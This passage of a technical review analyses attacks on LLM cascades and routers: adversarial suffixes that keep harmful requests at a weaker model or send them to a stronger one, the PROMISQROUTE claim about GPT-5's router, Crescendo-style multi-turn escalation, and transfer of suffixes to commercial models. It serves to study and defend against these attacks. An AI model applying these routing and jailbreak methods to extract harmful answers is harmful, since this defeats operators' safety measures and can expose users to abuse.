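| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | 6.0% | 41.0% |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models were much harder to jailbreak. But Phi-3.5-mini resisted jailbreaks better than Mixtral-8x7B, which has about twelve times as many parameters. In a cascade that ran Phi-3.5-mini first and Mixtral second, the weaker first model would be harder to jailbreak. Operators order models by cost and capability, and that order may not match how reliably the models refuse harmful requests.

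The gap between small and large models may also come partly from how they were tested. Pal ran most of the small models locally in a compressed form and used hosted services for the large ones, so size isn't the only difference between them. The automatic judge's harmfulness ratings also matched a human checker's less often for the most vulnerable models.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) removes much of this uncertainty by controlling the models' post-training. On a scale from 0 to 1, mean vulnerability was 0.78 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.70 for those with 300 million and 0.49 for those with a billion. However, even the largest of these is smaller than the 3-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues used as a weak stage, so the results provide little evidence about the gap between a typical weak stage and a strong model.

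Other comparisons found that training matters more than size. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters with eleven jailbreak methods and with plain harmful requests. The average success rate was above 40% on 61% of the models, and training details explained the differences between models better than size did. For example, adding a stage of direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, usually made models less robust than supervised fine-tuning alone. These results don't contradict Pal's, because a comparison that stops at 5 billion parameters can't show how much safer a 70-billion-parameter model would be.

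*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also reports that safety didn't consistently increase with model size across seven models. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, 31% on a Llama model with 3 billion and 18% on a Llama model with 8 billion. Larger models tended to be safer, but with so few models the trend wasn't statistically significant.

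Some attacks work better on larger models. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) describes one that uses a model's reasoning ability to elicit harmful content. The larger model in each family was more vulnerable, by an average of about 8 to 12 percentage points depending on the dataset. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025), which covers a different attack, also found that success rose with size in every family tested except Llama-3. Both papers suggest that more capable models follow instructions better, including those in a jailbreak. An attacker using such a prompt would want it to reach the strong model.

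An operator therefore has to compare the cascade's two models directly. In the router experiments of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to about 10% of the harmful prompts and Mixtral-8x7B to 76%. Pal's results suggest that Mixtral is unusually easy to jailbreak for its size, so many other pairs will have a smaller gap.

### How jailbreak prompts widen the gap

An operator who tests both models only with plain requests can badly underestimate the difference between them. In Pal's results, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B were 7 percentage points apart on plain requests and 39 points apart on jailbreak prompts.

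The jailbreak prompts raised the odds of a harmful answer (the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one) by a similar factor in both models. The odds rose from about 0.10 to 1.05, or 11-fold, for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.018 to 0.144, or 8-fold, for the 72-billion-parameter model. Because the smaller model started with higher odds, it ended up giving harmful answers more than half the time, compared with about one time in eight for the larger model. Across all twelve models, the odds rose about 6- to 18-fold.

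There is thus good evidence that a prompt can make a weak stage comply. Some small models comply even without a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues found that 37% of the models they tested gave harmful answers to more than half of plain requests. None of the models Pal tested did so for more than 17% of them, so the result depends heavily on the choice of models and questions.

Even a successful jailbreak of a weak model may produce little that the attacker can use. When Pal used jailbreak prompts, 31% of replies from the smallest Qwen model were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, compared with 1.4% from the largest. Wang and colleagues found that some small models repeated the same harmful sentences. An attacker who wants working technical instructions may therefore get nothing useful from a weak model, but it can write an abusive message well enough to do harm.

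### What the decision module learned to accept

A decision module's standard for a good answer depends on its training. A module trained on a shop's customer questions has probably learned to treat refusals as bad answers and fluent, complete replies as good ones. When a request is harmful, such a module might escalate if the weak model refuses and accept the answer if it complies.

Sun and colleagues set aside 3,000 harmful requests to train the module they attacked, with refusal as the correct answer. A module that learns to recognise correct answers from such data also acts as a safety check, because it learns to escalate harmful answers. An ordinary cascade may lack this protection, so it could be easier to attack than theirs.

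Cascades that rely on the weak model's confidence or on agreement between its answers also cannot tell harmful answers from harmless ones, since a model can be equally confident and consistent in both.

### An experiment with 200 harmful requests

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on the two-stage cascade from their cost experiments (Qwen2.5-3B, then Phi-3.5-MoE). They took 200 plain harmful requests, written by GPT-4, from the WildJailbreak dataset and appended their own suffixes instead of using the dataset's ready-made jailbreaks. A separate model judged whether each final answer was unsafe. Any other answer counted as blocked, even if it was garbled rather than a refusal.

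The joint attack in the table targets the weak model and the decision module together.

| Text added to the request | Early exit | Escalated | Blocked | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 67% | 97% | 3% |
| Random suffix | 22.5% | 77.5% | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| Suffix aimed at the weak model only | 21.5% | 78.5% | 81% | 19% |
| Suffix aimed at the decision module only | 47% | 53% | 66% | 34% |
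| Joint attack, aiming for early exit | 77.5% | 22.5% | 18% | 82% |
| Joint attack, aiming for escalation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 86.5% | 13.5% |

Attacking only the weak model did little better than random text. The decision module escalated more requests than usual, and the strong model refused most of them, so an attacker who only knows how to jailbreak the weak model will often fail.

The suffix that targeted only the module raised the share of harmful answers to 34%, although it was not designed to make the weak model comply. If the strong model refused about as reliably as usual, nearly all of these harmful answers came from the weak model. Qwen2.5-3B may therefore give harmful answers to many plain requests, which the module normally catches. The suffix could also have accidentally weakened the model's refusals, as random text might.

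Only the joint attack kept most of the requests at the weak model and got harmful answers to them. It also reduced the normalised token cost from 24.8 to 6.4 and the average time per query from 2.4 to 1.1 seconds.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on a three-stage cascade, with Mistral-7B between the other two models. Attacking the first stage and its decision module reduced the share of blocked requests from 98% to 31%. Attacking the second stage and its module instead reduced it to 58%. The attack was slightly less successful than on the two-stage cascade, although they argue elsewhere that more stages make a cascade more vulnerable. The two cascades used different decision modules, so comparing them doesn't settle whether adding stages increases vulnerability.

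### How many harmful answers came from the strong model?

A harmful answer can come from either stage, so the success of the joint attack doesn't mean that the weak model produced every one:

**share of harmful answers = harmful early exits + harmful answers from the strong model**

In the joint attack, 77.5% of requests stopped at the weak model, but 82% got a harmful answer. Even if every answer from the weak model was harmful, the strong model must have given harmful answers to another 4.5% of requests. That is 9 of the 45 requests that reached it, or 20%, and the share was higher if the weak model refused any.

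Sun and colleagues report the strong model's block rate only for requests without a suffix, where it blocked 98.5% on its own. It failed on far more than 1.5% of the 45 escalated requests. The attack may have escalated the requests that the strong model was worst at refusing, or the suffix may have weakened its refusals too.

The version of the joint attack that aims for escalation better shows how the strong model handles such suffixes. It sent 91.5% of the requests to the strong model, and 13.5% of all requests got a harmful answer. At most 8.5 points of this can have come from early exits, so the strong model failed on between 5% and 15% of the requests it received and refused the rest. It failed less often on clean requests.

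Most of the difference between 13.5% and 82% therefore seems to come from where the requests stopped. This supports the idea that a cascade can expose users to a less safe model. But the two versions used different suffixes, and neither suffix was designed to jailbreak the strong model. An attacker who could optimise a suffix directly against Phi-3.5-MoE might do much better than 15%.

Sun and colleagues write that their attack raised jailbreak success by 79% over attacking the strong model alone, but their results don't include that comparison. The figure matches the fall in the share of requests blocked by the cascade, from 97% to 18%, which is 79 percentage points. The increase of "up to 81.4%" that they also report is the same fall divided by 97%. Both figures compare the cascade with and without the attack. Testing whether a cascade is less robust than its strongest model would also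 require attacking the strong model on its own.

### When the weak model's answer reaches the strong model

A jailbreak can also spread from one stage to the next. If the weak model produces harmful text that is then passed to the strong model, this text might make the strong model more likely to comply. In the attack described so far, the harmful request never reaches the strong model.

Sun and colleagues' cascades never pass the weak model's answer to the strong model, so their results can't show whether a harmful draft would help to jailbreak it.

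A cascade in which the strong model corrects the weak model's draft would create such a path. So would an ordinary chatbot that keeps a conversation history. If the weak model answers the first message and the second escalates to the strong model, the strong model usually needs the first answer as context. It may be unable to distinguish that answer from one of its own.

An attacker could use this by first sending a request that stops at the weak model and then asking a harder follow-up question. Wang and colleagues tested a related method, Crescendo, on single models. The attacker starts with harmless messages and gradually steers the conversation towards a forbidden topic. Crescendo relies on the model's own earlier answers, and in a cascade those answers could come from a model that refuses less often.

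Passing the draft forward could also help the defender. A harmful draft gives the strong model more evidence that the request is harmful than the request alone does, especially if the request's wording hides its purpose. The draft could help or hurt the defender, depending on whether the system presents it as text to review or as the strong model's own previous answer.

### The claim about GPT-5's router

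On 19 August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, the security company Adversa AI published *PROMISQROUTE*. It made the well-publicised claim that a few added words could make GPT-5's router send a harmful request to a weaker model, where old jailbreaks worked again.

At launch, GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. According to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and the user's explicit intent. This design let users influence which model answered. Adversa AI had to show that users could use this influence to get around a refusal.

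Adversa AI's evidence is a series of screenshots. A complicated jailbreak failed on GPT-5 in its default setting. With a short, harmless-looking opening added, the same jailbreak worked, and the answer appeared very quickly. When the company selected the reasoning model by hand, the model took almost a minute and refused. Adversa AI concluded that the opening had caused GPT-5 to route the request to a smaller model.

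That explanation is plausible, but the screenshots don't establish it. The model that answers also reads the added opening, which could have weakened its refusal without changing the router's choice. Language models' answers also vary between attempts, and Adversa AI doesn't say how often each version succeeded. A quick answer could come from a smaller model or from one that reasoned less before replying. The company admits that it couldn't confirm which model had answered in an earlier trial that asked for an older model by name.

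A better test would repeat each prompt many times, with and without the opening, on the default setting and on each model selected by hand. If the opening helped only on the default setting, where the router picks the model, the router would be the likely cause. ChatGPT's label showing which model wrote an answer would be stronger evidence of the model used than response speed.

A successful jailbreak doesn't show that the router was at fault either, because a new model can have weaknesses of its own. Security Boulevard reported that two other security companies had jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, and Adversa AI blamed the router for how easy this was.

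Later accounts made the claim sound more certain than the evidence allows. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* presents the routing flaw as an established discovery. It quotes Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief executive, and includes no comment from OpenAI. It also warns that a weaker model could be used to jailbreak GPT-5 Pro, but Polyakov describes a request that succeeds because the older, weaker model runs it, without spreading to a stronger one.

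Zhang and colleagues then cited the episode in their paper on router attacks as an example of attackers hijacking GPT-5's router. They did not test the router, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the claim. They also repeated Adversa AI's estimate that routing saves OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year. Adversa AI based this estimate on guesses about each model's share of traffic and warned readers not to treat those guesses as facts.

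In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to a reasoning model on its free and Go plans, so attackers on those plans no longer need a trick to keep a harmful request at the model the plan assigns. This helps them if that model is easier to jailbreak than the more expensive ones.

### Rerouting for safety

An operator can use the same routing to protect users, by sending sensitive requests to the model that handles them best, regardless of cost. Adversa AI lists "hardened models for sensitive topics" among the things routers select, but gives no evidence that a particular product does this.

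Routers that estimate difficulty don't reliably send harmful prompts to the strong model by themselves. Zhang and colleagues measured the median score that four routers gave to their harmful prompts and to ordinary questions. On the matrix-factorisation router, the median was 0.10 for harmful prompts and 0.16 for open-ended questions. A threshold that split the open-ended questions evenly between the two models would therefore send more than half of the harmful prompts to the weak one. The BERT router had the same problem, with medians of 0.42 and 0.51. The LLM router scored harmful prompts higher, with medians of 0.16 and 0.11, so most of them would go to the strong model.

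Safety rerouting therefore needs a separate signal, such as a classifier that detects signs of danger and overrides the usual choice of model. This could help users who aren't attackers, such as those in Chen's analysis whose messages about self-harm reached the strong model less often. It would be less reliable against attackers, who can disguise harmful requests, and each false alarm would send an ordinary question to the expensive model.

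The weak model can be the better destination for a harmful request. The risk of a harmful answer is the chance that the model complies multiplied by the chance that its answer is good enough to be dangerous. In an invented example, a strong model complies with 10% of requests for dangerous technical instructions, and 90% of its answers would work. A weak model complies with 50%, but only 10% of its answers would work. The risk is therefore 9% with the strong model and 5% with the weak one.

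| Model | Complies | Answers that would work | Requests that lead to a working answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Weak | 50% | 10% | 5% |

Here the weak model is the safer choice, although it is five times as likely to comply. A provider could sensibly send such requests to a less capable model. An attacker who wanted working instructions would then try to avoid the safety classifier and reach the strong model.

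Abusive messages written by a weak model can do as much harm as those written by a strong one, so the provider would do better to send requests for them to whichever model refuses more reliably. A rule that sends every sensitive request to the same model would be wrong for some of them.

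## One prompt with several aims, and attacks on unknown systems

An attacker might want a cascade's answers to be both expensive and wrong, but these aims conflict. A query costs most when it reaches the strong model, which is also the model most likely to answer it correctly. A wrong or harmful answer from the weak model is most likely to go uncorrected if the query stops there, which also keeps the query cheap.

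Router experiments show the conflict. Zhang and colleagues cut the maths score on the matrix-factorisation router from 38 to 15 by pushing questions to a weaker model, and raised it from 38 to 58 by pushing them to a stronger one. The picture frame that Liu and colleagues used to force escalation also made the answers more accurate.

In a two-stage cascade, suppose the attacker has made every early exit wrong. Correct answers can then come only from the strong model:

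**share correct = escalation rate × strong model's accuracy on escalated queries**

If the weak model's answers are all wrong and the strong model is right 80% of the time, escalating 25% of queries leaves 20% of the answers correct, and escalating 90% leaves 72% correct. Each extra escalation raises the cost but probably also corrects an answer. To maximize both cost and errors, the attacker would have to make the strong model fail too.

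### How the joint attack works

In each round of the joint attack, Sun and colleagues first extend the suffix with text that spoils the weak model's answer, then with text that changes the module's decision.

The weak model also reads the second piece, so this piece can undo the first step. In one of their examples, the correct label for a headline about the ratio of gold to platinum prices is "none". Without a suffix, the weak model answered "up" and the module sent the query on. With the suffix, the weak model answered "none" and the module accepted it, so the attack produced a correct answer at a lower cost.

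The attack succeeded on a headline about a crash in gold and silver prices. The weak model's answer changed from "neutral" to "up", and both were wrong. The module had rejected the first answer but accepted the second, so the headline never reached the strong model, which might have corrected the answer.

To avoid correcting wrong answers, the search for the second piece first looks for text that leaves the weak model's answer unchanged. If it finds none, it accepts text that changes a wrong answer into a different wrong answer. If that also fails, it ignores the weak model's answer and considers only the module.

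Sun and colleagues ran the attack with and without this rule. With the rule, the cascade became less accurate and more expensive, and the second step restored fewer correct answers.

The algorithm takes a single question and its correct answer as input, and the published examples all have different suffixes. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer and repeat the search for each question. By contrast, Shafran and colleagues could put the same text in front of every question. The extra work matters less to someone with a few harmful requests than to a saboteur who needs thousands of different queries.

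### Choosing between errors and cost

Sun and colleagues balance the aims with a setting *p*, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the weak model's answer is still correct after the first step, the search always targets escalation, because an early exit would give the user a correct answer. If the answer is already wrong, the search targets escalation with probability *p* and an early exit otherwise.

The table shows the results on SQuAD 2.0 for the two-stage Qwen cascade from the cost experiments.

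| Text added to the question | Correct | Escalated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 42% | 102.4 |
| Random suffix | 68.5% | 77.5% | 215.2 |
| Suffix aimed at the weak model only | 70% | 87% | 242.6 |
| Suffix aimed at the decision module only | 53.5% | 60.5% | 168.2 |
| Joint attack, *p* = 0 | 16% | 26% | 61.3 |
| Joint attack, *p* = 0.2 | 29.5% | 39.5% | 94.1 |
| Joint attack, *p* = 0.4 | 41% | 51.5% | 141.5 |
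| Joint attack, *p* = 0.6 | 49.5% | 62% | 172.3 |
| Joint attack, *p* = 0.8 | 57.5% | 77.5% | 214.4 |
| Joint attack, *p* = 1 | 66% | 91% | 254.9 |

Attacking only the weak model is a poor way to cause errors, because the module catches many of the resulting wrong answers and the strong model corrects them. This attack left slightly more answers correct than random text did. Attacking only the module causes more errors, but the weak model still answers many questions correctly, and an early exit can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

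The joint attack's advantage was largest at *p* = 0, where only 16% of the answers were correct. At *p* = 0.6 its result was close to the module-only suffix's. At *p* = 0.8 it escalated as many questions as random text and cost about the same, but accuracy was 11 percentage points lower. At *p* = 1 it cost more than the weak-model suffix, but the difference was within the variation between repeated runs.

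The formula above fits these results fairly well. At every setting of *p*, the share of correct answers was between 62% and 80% of the escalation rate, as expected if nearly all early exits were wrong. The strong model alone answers 86.5% of the questions correctly when they have no suffix, but at *p* = 1, when it received nearly all the questions, it answered at most 73% of them correctly. The suffix therefore makes the strong model get some questions wrong as well, although the search targets only the weak model and the module.

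This side effect lets the attack raise cost and lower accuracy at once. At *p* = 0.4, cost rose by 38% and accuracy fell from 84% to 41%. The attack can change either measure more when it targets only that one.

A low setting may be more dangerous for an operator who monitors only cost. At *p* = 0.2, the cost and the escalation rate were both slightly below normal, but fewer than a third of the answers were correct.

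The two largest effects that Sun and colleagues report come from different attacks, on different cascades and at opposite settings of *p*. The largest loss of accuracy, 84.6%, comes from the three-stage cascade at *p* = 0, although they describe it in the text as a two-stage result. That attack cut the share of correct answers from 81% to 12.5% and the cost from 110.3 to 75.1. The largest rise in cost, 148.9%, comes from the two-stage cascade at *p* = 1, where 66% of the answers were still correct.

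### Using a suffix on a different cascade

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues made suffixes on one cascade and applied them unchanged to others. They used only suffixes made with *p* = 0, which were meant to cause wrong answers and early exits, not higher bills.

The most informative tests changed only the decision module, keeping GPT-2 as the weak model and Phi-3-medium as the strong one. Sun and colleagues had created the suffixes using the version with BERT as the decision module. The dataset appears to be the gold headlines, since the accuracies match those reported elsewhere for that task.

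| Decision module | Correct, normal → attacked | Cost, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (the original) | 78% → 21% | 10.4 → 9.3 |
| DistilBERT | 79.5% → 28.5% | 13.5 → 8.6 |
| GPT-2 | 76% → 43% | 10.8 → 13.7 |
| ALBERT | 75% → 52% | 12.1 → 19.2 |

The suffixes cut the weak model's own accuracy from 48% to 16% in all four cascades, so the differences come from the modules. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, and the suffixes worked nearly as well on it. ALBERT seems to have rejected many of the wrong answers, so the strong model corrected more of them and the cost rose by 58.7%.

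That was the largest rise in cost in any transfer test. The cost rose in four of the 26 tests on cascades of open models and fell in the other 22. In those four, a suffix designed to stop queries early had failed, and random text also raises costs. An attacker who doesn't know the module may therefore be unable to choose between causing errors and raising the bill.

The transfer results don't support a general rule about whether extra stages make a cascade easier to attack. Sun and colleagues argue that they do, citing the worst result, in which a three-stage cascade's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 13%. But four of the six three-stage cascades of open models lost only 21% to 23% of their accuracy, about as little as the least affected two-stage cascade.

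### Cascades built on commercial models

Sun and colleagues also replaced the open models with commercial ones. The table shows four of these tests, all using suffixes made on the GPT-2 cascade. The costs seem to cover the whole test set, since they would be implausibly high for a single headline.

| Models, cheapest first | Correct, normal → attacked | Cost, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% → 76% | $0.52 → $0.44 |
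| Grok-3-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% → 74.5% | $0.38 → $0.21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% → 75.5% | $0.19 → $0.14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Kimi K2, GPT-5.1 | 93.5% → 70.5% | $0.31 → $0.17 |

The suffixes reduced accuracy on models that the attacker had never searched against. Sun and colleagues write that the attack also increased computational cost in the commercial configurations, but their tables show that the cost fell in every one. They would have had to test suffixes made with *p* = 1 to find out whether an attacker can raise the cost of running such a cascade.

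The lower bills are consistent with an attack that aims for early exits. The costs of the separate Grok and Claude models suggest that the escalation rate fell from about 32% to 12%. The drop in cost is also indirect evidence that the search made a difference, because random text had raised the cost in every white-box test. A direct comparison with random text on the commercial models would have been better evidence.

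The attacker also had an advantage that a real one might lack, because the decision module in the Grok cascade was BERT, the same type of model that Sun and colleagues had used to make the suffixes. They replaced the models that write the answers but kept small open models (BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2) as decision modules. Grok-3-mini alone answered 81.5% of the clean questions correctly, so just making the module accept every answer would have caused 12.5 points of the 19.5-point fall. The tests therefore show what can happen when the attacker guesses the kind of module correctly, but not how a commercial product with a different check would respond.

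Wrong answers also seem to transfer more easily than jailbreaks. Sun and colleagues' default search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers first used to jailbreak single models. *Misrouter* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that activate only part of their network for each token, found that GCG jailbreaks made on open models almost never worked on commercial services. This is consistent with the results above, since mislabeling a headline is a much smaller change than abandoning a refusal. But the high jailbreak rate in the white-box cascade may not carry over to commercial models.

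Whether a jailbreak transfers also depends on the source and target models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes made on a Llama 3.2 model worked better on a Qwen model with less safety training than Qwen suffixes did on the Llama model. An attacker might therefore do better developing suffixes on a model that refuses more reliably than the target's weak stage, though this evidence comes from a single pair of models. Shafran and colleagues found that text made for one router also loses some of its effect on others.

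Transfer is easier when the attacker knows the weak model but not the questions. Liu and colleagues made a frame using images from MMBench and put it around images from MMMU and ScienceQA. It still forced nearly every query up to the strong model. They also replaced the strong model with one from another developer, and the cascade was still more accurate under attack than without it. Neither test changed the weak model, which the frame has to mislead.

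### Searching without gradients

The default search uses gradients, so it needs access to the models' parameters. Sun and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which needs only the results of trial queries. It starts with many candidate suffixes, keeps those that work best, and combines and alters them to produce the next set.

They tested this version on classifying news topics, gold headlines and legal sentences. They report that the attack was slightly weaker than with gradients but still effective. Keeping the parameters secret is therefore not enough to prevent the attack.

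However, the attacker in this experiment knew the general structure of the cascade and could query its models separately or see part of the routing output. Someone using a shop's chatbot would find it harder to tell whether a candidate affected the weak model or the module. Sun and colleagues also don't say how many queries the genetic search needed, so it's unclear how much effort a real attack would take.

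### Limits of the experiments

With only 200 test questions, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The fall from 94% to 74.5% on the Grok cascade is far too large to be due to this error, but differences of two or three points between configurations mean little. The small standard deviations that Sun and colleagues report measure variation between repeated runs on the same questions, so they don't account for the error from testing so few.

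Many of the cascades also begin with a very weak model. In 18 of the 33 configurations, the first stage has at most 1.1 billion parameters. On the headlines task, GPT-2 was right 48% of the time and the small BLOOM model 39%. An attacker who forces early exits in such a cascade gets many wrong answers without misleading the weak model. The commercial weak models scored between 80% and 82.5%, which helps explain why their cascades lost less accuracy. An operator with a good weak model should expect accuracy losses closer to those of the commercial cascades.

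Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The GPT-2 cascade has a normal accuracy of 78% on the headlines in two tables, but its normal cost is 10.37 in one and 13.43 in the other. The attack at *p* = 0 lowers the cost by 10% in the first table and by 46% in the second. The normal accuracy of the Qwen cascade is 85% in some transfer tables and 89% in others, and the percentage loss printed beside it fits only the higher figure. The paper also gives two default lengths for the suffix. Its ethics statement says that all experiments used open-source models, although some tested commercial systems.

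These errors cast little doubt on the main pattern, because accuracy fell in every transfer test, usually by far more than the discrepancies. But the errors make the exact changes in cost unreliable, especially the small ones.

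## Is a cascade less robust than its strongest model?

Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade is generally more vulnerable than its strongest model used alone, because the strong model never answers the queries that stop at a weaker one. They support this with a short proof that doesn't require an attacker, so they call the weakness structural.

### Where the two systems differ

Suppose the cascade and the strong model receive the same text. Every query stops at exactly one stage, so the stages divide the queries into groups that don't overlap. Let Sᵢ be the group that stops at stage i, out of *l* stages. The cascade's error rate adds up the errors that each model makes on its own group:

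**cascade error = Σ P(Sᵢ) × P(model i is wrong | Sᵢ), for i = 1 to l**

The strong model alone would answer every group itself:

**strong-model error = Σ P(Sᵢ) × P(strong model is wrong | Sᵢ), for i = 1 to l**

In the last group, the strong model answers in both systems, so that term cancels when we subtract:

**cascade error − strong-model error = Σ P(Sᵢ) × [P(model i is wrong | Sᵢ) − P(strong model is wrong | Sᵢ)], for i = 1 to l − 1**

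A cascade and its strongest model can differ only on queries that stop early. Suppose 60 of 100 queries stop early in a hypothetical two-stage cascade. The weak model gets 10% of these wrong, and the strong model would have got 5% wrong. The cascade's overall error rate is then higher by 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.05), or 3 percentage points.

The result so far holds for any cascade. Sun and colleagues then assume that the strong model is at least as accurate as the earlier model on every group that stops early, and more accurate on at least one. Under this assumption, every term in the sum is zero or positive and at least one is positive, so the cascade makes more errors than the strong model alone.

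They describe this assumption as mild because later models are usually more capable. But a two-stage cascade has only one early group, so assuming that the strong model is more accurate on that group is the same as assuming that the cascade is less accurate than the strong model. The proof shows that any difference between the two systems comes from that group, but only a measurement can show which system is better. In longer cascades, the assumption is stronger than necessary, since a loss at one stage can outweigh a gain at another.

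The same formula works for jailbreaks with "is wrong" replaced by "gives a harmful answer". The assumption is then that the strong model refuses at least as reliably as the weak model on the requests that stop early. This is separate from the assumption about accuracy, and it may fail for pairs such as Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral-8x7B, where the smaller model resisted jailbreaks better in Pal's tests.

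### How an attack widens the gap

An attacker can make more queries stop early. If 90 of the 100 queries in the example stop early and the two error rates stay the same, the gap grows from 3 to 4.5 points.

The attacker can also raise the weak model's error rate, relative to the strong model's, on the queries that stop early. If 60 queries still stop early, but the weak model gets half of them wrong and the strong model would get 10% wrong, the gap is 24 points. The attacker can do this without changing any of the weak model's answers, by making the decision module accept the wrong ones and escalate the right ones. If 90 queries stop early at the same error rates, the gap is 36 points.

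Sun and colleagues' results on the gold headlines show how these effects combine. Without an attack, the cascade stopped at its weak model for 45% of the headlines. It was right 78% of the time overall, and its strong model, Phi-3-medium, was right 76% of the time. This 2-point lead means the weak model's error rate on the headlines it answered was about 4 points lower than the strong model's would have been (2 ÷ 0.45).

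Under the joint attack that aims for early exits, about 79% of the headlines stopped early. The cascade was right 21% of the time, and the strong model was right 63% of the time on the same attacked text. On the early exits, the weak model's error rate was therefore about 53 points higher than the strong model's (the 42-point accuracy gap ÷ 0.79). This is approximate because the share of early exits comes from a separate table, where the cascade's accuracy is 23% rather than 21%.

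With the original error rates, the extra early exits would have increased the cascade's lead from 2 points to about 3.5. With the new error rates but only 45% early exits, the cascade would have been about 24 points behind. The extra early exits increased the deficit to 42 points.

### When the strong model isn't better

The result on clean headlines is a weak counterexample to the assumption. Sun and colleagues tested 200 headlines, so the cascade led by four. Even if those four were the only headlines that just one system got right, a 4–0 split would happen by chance one time in eight.

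Without an attack, six of their 33 cascades beat the strong model they contained, three tied with it and 24 did worse. All six wins involved Phi-3-medium, the least accurate of the strong models, and the largest was 3.5 points. These cascades seem to share the same test questions, so the six wins are not independent evidence. The two-stage white-box experiments also covered eight other datasets, one of them on both cascades, and the strong model was 0.5 to 3 points ahead every time. The assumption therefore usually held in their experiments, but the differences without an attack were small.

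A cascade can win because the models make different mistakes. For two stages, the gap can also be written as

**share that stop early with the weak model wrong and the strong model right − share that stop early with the weak model right and the strong model wrong**

A cascade beats its strong model if, among the questions it doesn't escalate, the weak model alone is right more often than the strong model alone would be. Questions that both models get wrong don't affect this comparison.

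A cascade seems most likely to outperform its strongest model when its models are about equally good. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), two image classifiers that were each right about 82% of the time reached up to 90% as a cascade. This is far from the usual pairing of a cheap, weaker model with an expensive, stronger one. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports gains of 1.9 to 3.3 points over the strongest member on three types of task, large enough to rule out chance. But that system runs its strongest model first and uses weaker ones only when it is uncertain, the reverse of the order in a cost-saving cascade.

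Other cascades gain little because their models make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied cascades of models that grade written answers. The cheap grader's confidence usually somewhat predicted its errors, but the errors it shared with other graders were most common among its most confident verdicts, which a cascade keeps. In the best cascade for each main test set, at most 14 kept verdicts were right where the fallback model was wrong. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) included an image experiment in which the most accurate cascade scored 0.26 points below its large model, at less than half the cost.

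Sun and colleagues are therefore right that stopping early creates an opportunity for extra errors. Whether a cascade is less accurate than its strongest model depends on its models, decision module and the queries it receives.

### The same text or the same effort

The formula compares the cascade and the strong model on the same text, but an attacker would write different text for each. Robustness depends on how badly each system does on the text that harms it most. The proof doesn't cover this, because in it the attacker can't choose a new text for the strong model.

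In an invented example, a cascade is 30% accurate on attack text designed for the cascade, while its strongest model is 80% accurate on the same text. If the strongest model is only 25% accurate on attack text designed for that model, the cascade is the more robust of the two when each faces its own attack, even though it scored 50 points lower on the first text.

The main result of 21% against 63% has this problem. Sun and colleagues designed the suffixes to mislead the weak model and the decision module, but the strong model still lost 13 points. An attack aimed at the strong model would probably do more damage, but these results don't show whether it would push that model below 21%.

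Some strong models were much more fragile. Suffixes made on the GPT-2 cascade cut DeepSeek-R1-70B's accuracy from 85% to 51%, although the search for suffixes never used that model. The cascade that ended with DeepSeek fell to 45.5%, only 5.5 points below DeepSeek alone. The commercial strong models lost between 3 and 7.5 points. In all the transfer tests, the attacked cascade did worse than its strong model, but the gap depended heavily on how well the strong model withstood suffixes made on another cascade.

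Natural damage to images has a similar effect. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026), the large model kept a clear advantage over the small one on damaged CIFAR-10 images, and better escalation decisions could have raised the cascade's accuracy by about 19 points. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, severe damage removed the large model's advantage, so escalating would have helped much less.

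A fair test would attack the strong model directly, using the same questions, limit on added text and knowledge of the system as the attack on the cascade. The researcher would also have to decide what counts as equal effort. If each trial on the strong model costs 20 times as much as one on the weak model, an equal number of trials gives the strong model's attacker 20 times the budget. With equal budgets, the cascade's attacker gets far more trials, which is a disadvantage for the cascade even if it is no easier to fool per trial.

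Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that different numbers of attempts can also make attack success rates incomparable. They criticise a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 attempts per request and the other had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. If an attacker may keep trying until a cascade gives a harmful answer, a fair comparison must allow the same number of attempts against the strong model alone.

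The judge that labels answers as harmful can also distort the comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to raise false alarms on one system and miss harmful answers from the other. Weak models produce garbled replies more often, so a judge that mistakes those for harmful ones will make a cascade look less safe than it is. Researchers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

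### A guarantee against every attack

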